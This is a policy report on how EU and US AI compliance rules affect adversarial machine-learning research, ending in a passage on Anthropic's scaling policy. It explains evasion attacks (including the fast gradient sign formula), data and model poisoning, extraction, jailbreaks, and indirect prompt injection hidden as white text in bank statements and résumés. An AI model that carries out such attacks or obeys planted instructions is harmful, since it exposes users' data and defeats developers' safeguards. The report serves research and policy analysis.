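# Do Compliance Obligations Help or Hinder Adversarial Machine Learning Research?

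## What adversarial machine learning research is and who does it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. The earliest research examined how spammers reworded messages to get past filters that had learned to recognise spam. The field grew quickly about a decade ago, after researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. It now covers applications such as credit scoring, medical imaging and chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the vulnerability of these systems to their statistical nature. A model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote, so anyone who can influence the data, or find inputs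 on which the learned pattern fails, can influence the result.

For most of the field's history, developers decided for themselves how much to worry about attacks on their systems. Laws such as the EU AI Act now impose compliance obligations on some of them, meaning legal duties to meet a requirement and be able to prove it to an authority, an auditor or a court. Some of these duties concern robustness, which in this report means how well a system keeps working as intended under deliberate attack. The Act itself uses "robustness" only for accidental faults and puts attacks under "cybersecurity", as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Supporters expect such duties to create demand for better security research, while critics expect the paperwork to overwhelm the people who would do it. Judging between these views requires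 knowing what the research consists of and who pays for it.

### The attacks

A lender that takes applications online might use two models. One, the scorer, estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and loan purpose. The other, a large language model, processes uploaded payslips and bank statements, writes a summary for the loan officer and answers applicants' questions in a chat window.

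An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example, which CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European cybersecurity standard for AI systems, defines as a slightly changed input that produces significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

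x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the application, y the true outcome, L the model's error and ε the size of the step. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each field, the direction in which a small change raises the error, and the attack moves each field by ε in that direction. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, ran this and three other attacks on loans from the US platform Lending Club, changing only the fields that an applicant can change. Under the one-step attack, the share of eventual defaulters that a logistic regression model caught fell from 76% to 65%. A real applicant would find this attack harder to carry out because it requires access to the model's internals. Researchers give the attacker that access, in what they call a white-box attack, to see how bad the worst case is.

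Poisoning happens earlier, during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training records. A fraud ring could take out a few hundred small loans, all naming the same invented employer, and repay every one. Once the lender retrains its scorer with these loans in its data, naming that employer may count in an applicant's favour, and the ring can borrow large sums by naming it again. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself, for instance through a ready-made component that the lender downloads from a supplier.

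Confidentiality attacks extract information about a model or its training data. In model extraction, a competitor sends the scorer thousands of made-up applications and trains a copy on the answers. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which here would reveal that the person had once borrowed.

The lender's language model is open to further attacks. A jailbreak is text that gets a model past its safeguards so that it produces content its developer meant to block. For example, an applicant might coax the chat assistant into explaining how to forge a payslip. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions that divert the system from its intended job, such as an order to mark an incomplete file as complete. CEN-CENELEC's definition of direct injection covers most jailbreaks, and writers in the field do not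 always distinguish the two.

Indirect prompt injection is the most likely of these to reach a lender. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the system will later process, for example as white text on the white background of a bank statement. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which wrote up a 2022 expert workshop, reported that attacks on AI systems had mostly happened in research settings. That has changed, at least for documents. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ and found hidden injections in about 1%. But more than 90% of the injected text contained no instruction, only extra material such as invisible lists of skills, which would also work on a keyword filter. Probably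 200 or fewer résumés tried to give the model instructions.

### Research and routine testing

Here, work on attacking or defending models counts as research only if it produces knowledge that others can apply to another system. This includes new attacks. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best defended systems. It also includes new defences. The best known is adversarial training, in which developers add examples altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. One of the two résumé detectors that Zhang and colleagues built looks for hidden text. It renders each page as an image, extracts the text by machine, and has a second model list any text that appears in the extraction but not in the image. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a detector of hidden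 prompts for structured documents in general, which is close to what the lender needs.

Some researchers develop ways to measure how well attacks and defences work, and much of the field depends on these measurements. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wants. These rates are hard to compare unless everyone runs the same attempts, so researchers build shared test sets. *ResumeShield* (2026), for example, pairs a defence for résumé screening with an open benchmark of this sort.

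Then there are proofs. A certificate of robustness guarantees that, for a given input x, no change δ up to a fixed size can alter the output:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For the lender, this would mean that no combination of small adjustments to an application could reverse the decision. Such guarantees are scarce. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind modern cryptography often relies on, and that most defences are empirical, adopted because they seem to work. Zhang (2026) adds in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not scale cleanly to large ones.

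Routine testing applies known tools to one system and reports the result, as when the lender hires a firm to run a library of published attacks against its chat assistant and list the ones that worked. Such testing may be well worth the money. A tester who finds a way of hiding text that defeats every available detector, and can explain why, is doing research. The border is not always so clear, because research can also use existing tools. Running a detector on one résumé is a routine check, but running it on nearly 200,000 and analysing who hides what, and how, gave the field its first large measurement of the practice.

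In *Position*, a paper from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept two reasons for publishing research on attacks: to expose a real-world vulnerability where the potential harm is clear, or to advance scientific understanding through a problem defined well enough to study rigorously. Asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence and counting its compliance as a successful attack does neither.

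Much of the work that compliance obligations call for is known as red teaming, which means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail as an attacker would. The term covers both research and routine work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a practice with no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for assessment, and reports a worry that some of it is done for show. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, use organisational theory to explain why this might happen. When nobody can easily tell whether a safeguard works, organisations tend to put their effort into following the process instead. The prediction is about institutions in general and does not measure how often this happens in AI.

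What counts as a flaw is also less settled in machine learning than in ordinary software. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera, who may be attacking the system or just keeping the sun out of their eyes. A lender faces the same question when an applicant rounds up an income figure. Even when everyone agrees that a flaw is real, fixing it may require expensive retraining that could make the model perform worse on honest inputs. Finding flaws and fixing them are therefore separate jobs, often done by different people.

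### Who does the work, and who pays

Teams inside AI companies are paid by the developer and know its systems best. Obligations affect them most directly, since the law binds their employer, which will probably ask them for the evidence. They publish selectively. Zhang suspects that many working defences are never published because companies treat them as proprietary, and cites a survey whose authors knew of no industry defences for several kinds of model extraction. Companies do share some work, often jointly with universities. For example, the résumé study had an author from hireEZ, and the NIST taxonomy had one from Cisco.

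Academics live on university salaries and research grants, and they get both by publishing, so the publication system shapes what they choose to study. Many are also independent researchers, meaning here people who test a system without working for or being hired by its developer. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 review papers on AI security and privacy and counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences. The ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.10 to 1 in security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 in general AI ones. Zhang's explanation is that an attack paper needs one convincing break, whereas a defence has to hold up across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Review papers favour the topics they review, so the exact ratio deserves less weight than the consistent tilt towards attacks at the big security conferences. Compliance obligations affect academics mostly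 indirectly, through grants, the research questions that become fashionable, and the law on testing other people's systems.

Commercial testing firms mainly produce reports for paying clients, who own the reports and seldom have a reason to publish them. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners in China from technology companies, universities, government projects and independent red-teaming firms. Two of them said that the scope of their tests depended on what a client or their own organisation wanted. Compliance obligations bring testing firms new orders, which may pay for new techniques or just for more runs of the old ones. A firm that tests a model with access arranged by the developer is an external evaluator, a role that universities and government bodies can also fill.

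The UK's AI Security Institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of government funding, while its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The British institute publishes research but shares much of its work only with certain government agencies and companies. It has no regulatory power. Its 2026 job notice, *Misuse Red Team*, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, and The Star reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. This pay gap matters for any rule that leads more employers to compete for the same few specialists. In February 2026 the institute also announced the first 60 projects of a £27 million programme that funds outside researchers. These projects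 concern alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend, which overlaps only partly with adversarial work.

### Four questions for judging an obligation

A rule can easily both incentivise and hinder research, so a yes or no answer is not enough. Four narrower questions can be answered by measurement: how much research people do, what problems they work on, how good the research is, and whether others can see and use it.

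The amount of adversarial machine learning research is the easiest thing about it to measure and to misinterpret. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. The AI Act entered into force the following month, so the rapid growth in research was well under way before the Act could have caused it. Any rise in papers since then is weak evidence of the Act's effect unless someone compares regulated uses of AI with unregulated ones. Paper counts also omit the hours that specialists inside companies spend on research, which compliance work would reduce first.

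Zhang's attack-to-defence ratio is one usable indicator of which problems researchers choose. Another is how closely the research matches the systems people depend on. Niewzwaag and colleagues complain that most evidence on robustness comes from images and text, with little on the structured tables that lenders use. Their introduction mentions that credit scoring counts as high-risk under the AI Act, so their study may be an early case of a law steering researchers towards a neglected problem, though one paper's introduction is thin evidence for that.

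Quality is harder to judge, as the same study shows. It scores models on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of good and bad loans and 0.5 means guesswork. A transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots, here adapted to tables) scored 0.905 on honest applications with no special training. After training on the one-step gradient attack, it scored 0.980 against that attack. This is suspicious because the defended model did better under attack than the undefended one did on honest applications. The study attributes the result to the attack's fixed-size step, which leaves a pattern that the model learns to recognise. Against random corruption of the same fields, the defended model scored 0.858, slightly worse than the undefended model's 0.864. A lender that reported only the 0.980 would be accurate but misleading. Rando and colleagues think the problem is worse for language models,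 where researchers cannot agree on what a successful attack is, and they doubt that the growing literature represents progress.

Openness determines whether a finding is useful outside the organization that made it. Developers of closed models change them without notice, so an outsider who breaks one in March may be unable to repeat the result in April, and unable to tell whether the developer fixed the flaw or the test was faulty. Confidential test reports cause a more obvious loss. If the lender's contractor discovers a new way to hide text in a bank statement and the report goes into a compliance file, the lender's own detector may improve, but other lenders will have to discover the trick themselves.

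## What the rules require AI developers to show

The law increasingly determines how hard a lender's contractor has to try to break the lender's systems and who gets to read the report. The rules with the most direct effect are demonstrated robustness requirements, which oblige a developer to show through tests or other evidence, and not just a written policy, that a system withstands attack. The EU AI Act contains several, though lawmakers have postponed some of them. By contrast, US state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models, mainly oblige developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

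### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act places extensive duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Credit scoring counts as high-risk, so a lender that builds its own credit-scoring system is a provider with these duties.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. Its fifth paragraph requires them to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The Act does not name prompt injection,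 but it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err, which is broad enough to include it. The Act does not set a maximum attack success rate or specify which attacks a provider has to try.

Articles 8 and 9 partly define "appropriate". Article 8's state-of-the-art clause ties the requirements to the best generally acknowledged practice, so they become stricter as knowledge advances. "Generally acknowledged" probably excludes a defence that appeared in a single paper last month, so new research changes the requirements only after the field has accepted it. Article 9 requires a risk management system but allows some risk to remain if it is "judged to be acceptable". It also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand.

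The provider chooses those thresholds, and the choice can decide whether a system passes. In the Lending Club experiment, the logistic regression model caught 65% of eventual defaulters under the one-step attack. A lender using that model would pass its own test with a threshold of 60% and fail with one of 70%. The lender also chooses the attack, and a stronger one might lower the figure further. An authority could object that the threshold was too lax for the purpose, but it would need some idea of what competent lenders achieve, and there is little published evidence for tabular models.

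For most uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, providers check their own compliance and do not need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The lender must keep its technical documentation, including signed and dated test reports, for ten years and hand it over if the authority asks. For a bank, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor.

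Part of the evidence does become public. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, along with any known circumstances that could lower them. For most listed uses, these instructions go into a public EU database. A lender whose model did well against the one-step attack but worse under random corruption would arguably have to disclose the weakness, but it would have nothing to disclose if it had never tested for random corruption.

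None of this binds the lender yet. Article 15 was due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a few days before the deadline. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to the recitals, lawmakers delayed the requirements because standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing for businesses, notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when standards arrive, so companies should not count on another extension.

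Systems in use before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could therefore launch a scorer in November 2027 and not have to comply with Article 15 until it significantly changes the scorer's design. If authorities treat adding a new defence as a significant change, the rule would give lenders a reason not to add one.

Article 15 may not apply to the lender's language model, even though that is the part of the system that indirect prompt injection threatens. The chat window only answers questions. The summaries of payslips and bank statements feed into the credit decision, but the Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a summary of someone's spending counts as profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must document its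 reasoning before using the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

The Omnibus also changes who must tell whom about weaknesses. A company that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, say by adapting a chatbot to make credit decisions, becomes its provider. The original supplier must then tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted technical access for testing. Suppliers could therefore share a good deal of knowledge about attacks with the companies that need it, though privately. These duties do not apply if the supplier clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one, and many suppliers will presumably include this restriction in their terms.

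A new paragraph in Article 42 gives some providers another way to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Authorities must treat a high-risk system as meeting them if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products, and meets that law's essential requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the Omnibus repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The essential requirements concern product security in general, so the amount of adversarial testing will depend on how seriously manufacturers take attacks on the model in their risk assessments. The lender's scorer would probably not qualify because it runs on the lender's own servers and is not for sale.

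The Omnibus's most demanding provision on robustness is the amended Article 5, which bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for the purpose, as well as general-purpose image tools if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification. Those workarounds include ordinary jailbreaks but probably not retraining an openly released model. Providers must also correct circumvention that they observe or that others report. Fines for prohibited practices reach €35 million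 or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which should give image-model companies a strong interest in defences that withstand attack.

### From legal words to tests

"Appropriate" is hard to test. The EU usually addresses this with a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard. Once the Commission has accepted the standard, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Following it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show that it complies without the help of that presumption.

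The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write these standards. A joint committee of experts writes a draft and sends it out for public comment, and the national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC normally then vote on it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission officials review the published standard against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, have its reference published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts then and, according to the Commission's request for the AI Act standards, applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

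For attacks, the relevant draft is prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC released for enquiry in May 2026. It supports Article 15(5) and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. A provider following the draft first describes the system, the assets worth protecting and the setting in which the system runs. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests and documents. For the lender's scorer, the provider might note that applicants report their own income on an online form, identify the threat that they will adjust the figure, and test how many more defaulters are approved when they do.

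The clause on measures takes up about a dozen pages, with separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each kind of attack in Article 15. Threats specific to generative models, including large language models, get about one page, even though the draft's definitions cover both direct and indirect prompt injection. The clause may suit a credit-scoring system, but it offers much less help with the systems built around language models that many companies now deploy.

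Clause 11 sets out tests for the measures. It has headings for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, combined testing with red teams, and the events in a system's life that trigger testing. For adversarial testing, the provider identifies the relevant attacks, then designs and runs the tests. A separate heading covers assumptions about what the attacker knows.

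The attacker's knowledge matters a great deal to researchers. A white-box attacker knows far more than a real applicant, who may see only an approval or a refusal. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat, falls somewhere between the two. A hidden-text detector may catch nearly every résumé trick written by someone unaware of it but very few written by someone who has studied it. A test report is therefore weak evidence of security if it leaves out what the attacker knew. A standard that made providers state their assumptions would make reports easier to compare, though it would still matter which assumptions the standard accepted as sufficient.

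The clause ends with less than a page of acceptance criteria. The draft's stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but so short a section can hardly set pass marks for every attack and type of system. Providers will probably still decide for the most part what counts as good enough, as they do under Article 9.

The introduction sets out two principles. The first is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk, and there is no guarantee against all attacks. The second is that techniques are not equally mature or available for every type of system. If a specific technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use alternative measures and justify them in its technical documentation. For example, a lender using a large transformer, for which certificates of robustness may be unattainable, could rely on adversarial training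 plus human checks on unusual applications. This flexibility allows defences newer than the standard, but also weak defences with persuasive justifications. Because the documentation is confidential, outside specialists will rarely be able to tell which kind a provider has used.

The draft is not yet a standard. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026), shows that the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. National bodies then collected comments, in Lithuania from 15 May to 14 July. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, still listed the draft as under development. It may not need a final vote, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track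 that lets a draft skip the vote after a positive enquiry, with comments left for the next version.

Only a different standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists it as the first standard published in support of the Act, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that it was also the first whose reference the Commission had put in the Official Journal. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system, but not with Article 15.

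EN 18286 took roughly nine months from enquiry to publication and about four more to reach the Official Journal. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be listed there around the middle of 2027, some six months before Article 15 starts to apply to lenders. This estimate is rough because it rests on one example, and a standard on attacks may be more contentious than one on quality management. Providers that want to prepare earlier have to work from the draft.

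Outsiders have trouble following how these standards are written. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue offers the full draft for purchase, not for free. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent. Academics who study attacks have an interest in this process because the committee's choices about attackers and pass marks could influence what thousands of companies test.

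### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. A provider that did no adversarial testing would break the law even if its model were safe.

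These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Evidence of how the AI Act affects research will therefore come mainly from these duties, at least until the end of 2027.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter along with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission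 leaves the threshold unchanged, many companies will need people who can do this testing.

Signatories to the Code run lighter tests, which can be automated, throughout a model's life at trigger points they define in advance, such as a certain amount of training. Before release they carry out a full assessment, in which they identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and start again. The full assessment requires evaluations that are at least state of the art.

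An evaluation can understate the danger if the testers give up too early. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning the best available techniques for bringing out what a model can do. Where the concern is misuse, the testers' skill should match that of a realistic misuser. In the lender example, this would rule out declaring a chat assistant safe because it refused a single polite request to explain payslip forgery.

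The requirement on safeguards comes closest to adversarial machine learning. Measure 5.1 calls for safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains a model further on a small set of examples that teach it to stop refusing. Signatories must also evaluate how far attackers can circumvent, disable or subvert their safeguards. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", but the word cannot mean unbreakable, since the AI Security Institute has generated jailbreaks against the best defended systems. A provider will have to argue that breaking its safeguards takes enough effort, skill or time to keep the remaining risk acceptable. This requires research on how to measure these, which is much less settled than counting successful attacks.

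The Code also requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology, and to have adequate time, staff and computing power. Measure 8.2 extends these requirements to everyone responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these provisions, lists people, money, access to information and computing power among the resources that providers must allocate. A developer that follows the Code therefore cannot leave testing to an overworked safety team with no budget, but it can decide whether the extra resources go to new research or longer test runs.

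The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, which is more ambitious than Article 8's standard of what the field generally acknowledges. According to its recitals, signatories will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. One recital adds that the Code "should encourage" providers to advance the state of the art in safety and security. Its example is safeguards that block dangerous biological uses without hindering beneficial research, and it notes that such precision takes more technical effort. It also supports recognising a provider's own method if the provider can show that it is more efficient and at least as safe.

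A recital explains a rule's purpose and helps people interpret it, but creates no separate duty, so no signatory would breach the Code merely by failing to invent a better defence. The requirement to use the forefront of research could still have an effect similar to a duty to innovate, because once one laboratory publishes a better jailbreak test, the others need a reason not to use it. It could equally make laboratories slower to publish methods that they would then have to apply to every model. The Code is too new for anyone to have measured which effect is stronger.

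Most of the resulting evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories send it their safety framework and a report on each model, with test results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive material. Other terms cover access for outside evaluators and protect good-faith testers from retaliation. Another recital encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure with each other, so a new test may well spread among large developers without reaching a university.

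### Frontier-AI laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon.

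Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, how they apply safeguards and judge whether these are adequate, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

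The statute does not require a model to withstand jailbreaks, or a developer to test whether it does. A developer could hardly judge its safeguards adequate without trying to break them, but the law lets it choose the method and the standard. The law does require developers to follow their own published frameworks. This gives them a reason to write vaguely, because a company can face penalties for skipping adversarial testing it promised to do by named methods, but a promise of "rigorous evaluation" commits it to very little. A jailbreak that leads to no harm is not normally a critical safety incident, so the incident rules usually do not apply to it.

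California's law is still more open than the EU's, because it makes summaries of assessments public by default. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or public safety. A precise account of how a safeguard fails, which is what researchers working on defences would most like to read, is an obvious candidate for redaction.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 included a duty to keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, which would have been unusually useful for research. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that moved the law to California's model, which requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and puts a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge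 of oversight. Illinois and Connecticut also have frontier-AI laws.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What developers must show | To whom | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | An appropriate level of resilience to listed attacks, with tests against thresholds the provider sets | National authority on request; a notified body for some products | For most listed uses, the declared levels in the instructions for use; test reports stay confidential |
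| AI Act, Article 5, on sexual imagery | Reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent banned output, including under foreseeable misuse | Supervising authority, if it investigates | No duty to publish evidence |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing, carried out and documented, with state-of-the-art methods | AI Office | No general duty to publish results |
| Code of Practice (voluntary) | Safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure; state-of-the-art elicitation; qualified, well-resourced teams | AI Office | Summaries where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
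| California SB 53 | A safety framework and compliance with it; assessments of catastrophic risk; no set level of robustness | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Framework and assessment summaries, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly as in California | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services for incidents | Framework and assessment summaries, with redactions |

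## How a robustness requirement can pay for research

The case for requiring demonstrated robustness starts with the fact that a company bears only part of the harm when an attack on its model succeeds. If a hidden instruction in a bank statement makes a lender's language model leak other people's payslips, those people have to deal with the identity fraud, while the lender loses some customers and perhaps pays a fine. The lender therefore has reason to spend less on defence than everyone affected would want. A requirement makes weak defences more expensive for the lender, which raises the return on better ones. If no defence on the market meets the requirement, the lender has a reason to pay for the research needed to invent one.

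### The underinvestment model

Suppose that a lender who spends x million euros on defence prevents harm worth 20√x million. The square root means that each extra million achieves less than the last. Society's net gain is 20√x − x, and it peaks where one more million of spending prevents exactly one more million of harm:

10/√x = 1, so x = 100

If the lender bears a quarter of the harm, its own gain is only 5√x − x. It stops spending where 2.5/√x = 1, at x = 6.25. In this example, a company that bears a share s of the harm spends 100s², so one that bears half spends 25.

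The lender prevents 50 million of harm by spending 6.25 million, its preferred budget. Spending 100 million, the best level for society, would prevent 200 million. The lender won't spend that much voluntarily, because it would save only 50 million itself and so lose 50 million, whereas its preferred budget leaves it 6.25 million ahead. A law that demands the higher level therefore works only if the lender expects non-compliance to cost it more than 56.25 million in fines, lost sales and lawsuits.

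The company that makes a chatbot bears only a tiny share of the harm from the worst attacks. If someone tricks the chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, nearly all the victims will be people with no connection to the company.

The model so far describes spending, and not all spending goes to research. Suppose that published defences can prevent at most 120 million of harm, however much the lender buys. A rule that requires 100 million of prevention raises the lender's budget from 6.25 to 25 million, but the lender can spend all of it on existing products. If the rule requires 160 million, the lender must fund research, wait for a supplier to do it, or withdraw the system.

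Companies also underinvest in research more than in ordinary security, because others can copy a published defence, which leaves the inventor with even less of the benefit. A rule that applies to every lender helps, because a specialist firm can sell one invention to all of them. But the rule also gives each lender a reason to wait for another to pay for the research.

### Technology forcing

Technology forcing means setting a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet, so that technology that can meet it gets developed. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress told carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by about 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount a year later, although the industry did not have the technology to do so. The government later postponed the deadlines, and Congress loosened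 the nitrogen oxide target. Even so, most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and converters that reduced all three pollutants were common by the early 1980s.

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, and Environmental Regulation*, compared patenting in automotive emission-control technology between 1970 and 1998 with the changing standards, and found more invention when regulation was stricter. Patents are an imperfect measure, since companies also patent things that never reach a car. The study also covers only one industry under one set of rules, so it has no unregulated group for comparison.

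The business scholar Michael Porter made a broader claim in the 1990s, which economists now divide into weak and strong forms. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis is that well-designed regulation stimulates innovation. The strong form is that this innovation more than pays for the cost of complying. The car patents support the weak form, but the evidence across US manufacturing is more mixed. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, found that industries whose compliance costs rose later spent more on research and development, but found little evidence that they obtained more patents.

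The weak form is enough to argue for robustness requirements. In the lender example, the extra spending benefits society even though it leaves the lender worse off.

Cars are easier to regulate than AI in one important respect. An inspector can put a car on rollers and measure its exhaust, which does not adapt to the catalytic converter. Attackers adapt to defenses, so a legal limit on attack success rates could be out of date within months.

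The EU rules are also less ambitious than the Clean Air Act was. The state-of-the-art clause in Article 8 of the AI Act makes careless companies catch up with careful ones and requires little of the careful ones. The Code of Practice is stricter, but a provider at the forefront of research has already done most of what it requires.

A rule that requires companies to keep up with the state of the art can give them a reason not to advance it. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) raises the possibility that companies might worry that progress in understanding how models work internally would bring forward burdensome rules that depend on it. The same logic would apply to a company that found an effective but expensive defence.

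### A requirement that a company set itself

The closest thing to technology forcing in adversarial machine learning came from a company, not a government. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed the company to putting stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability.

One threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic science education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), safeguards had to make such a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Under the 2025 text of the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as past the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

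The requirement was well ahead of the available defences. In February 2025, more than ten years after researchers first described such attacks, Anthropic still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's web summary of its work on the problem.

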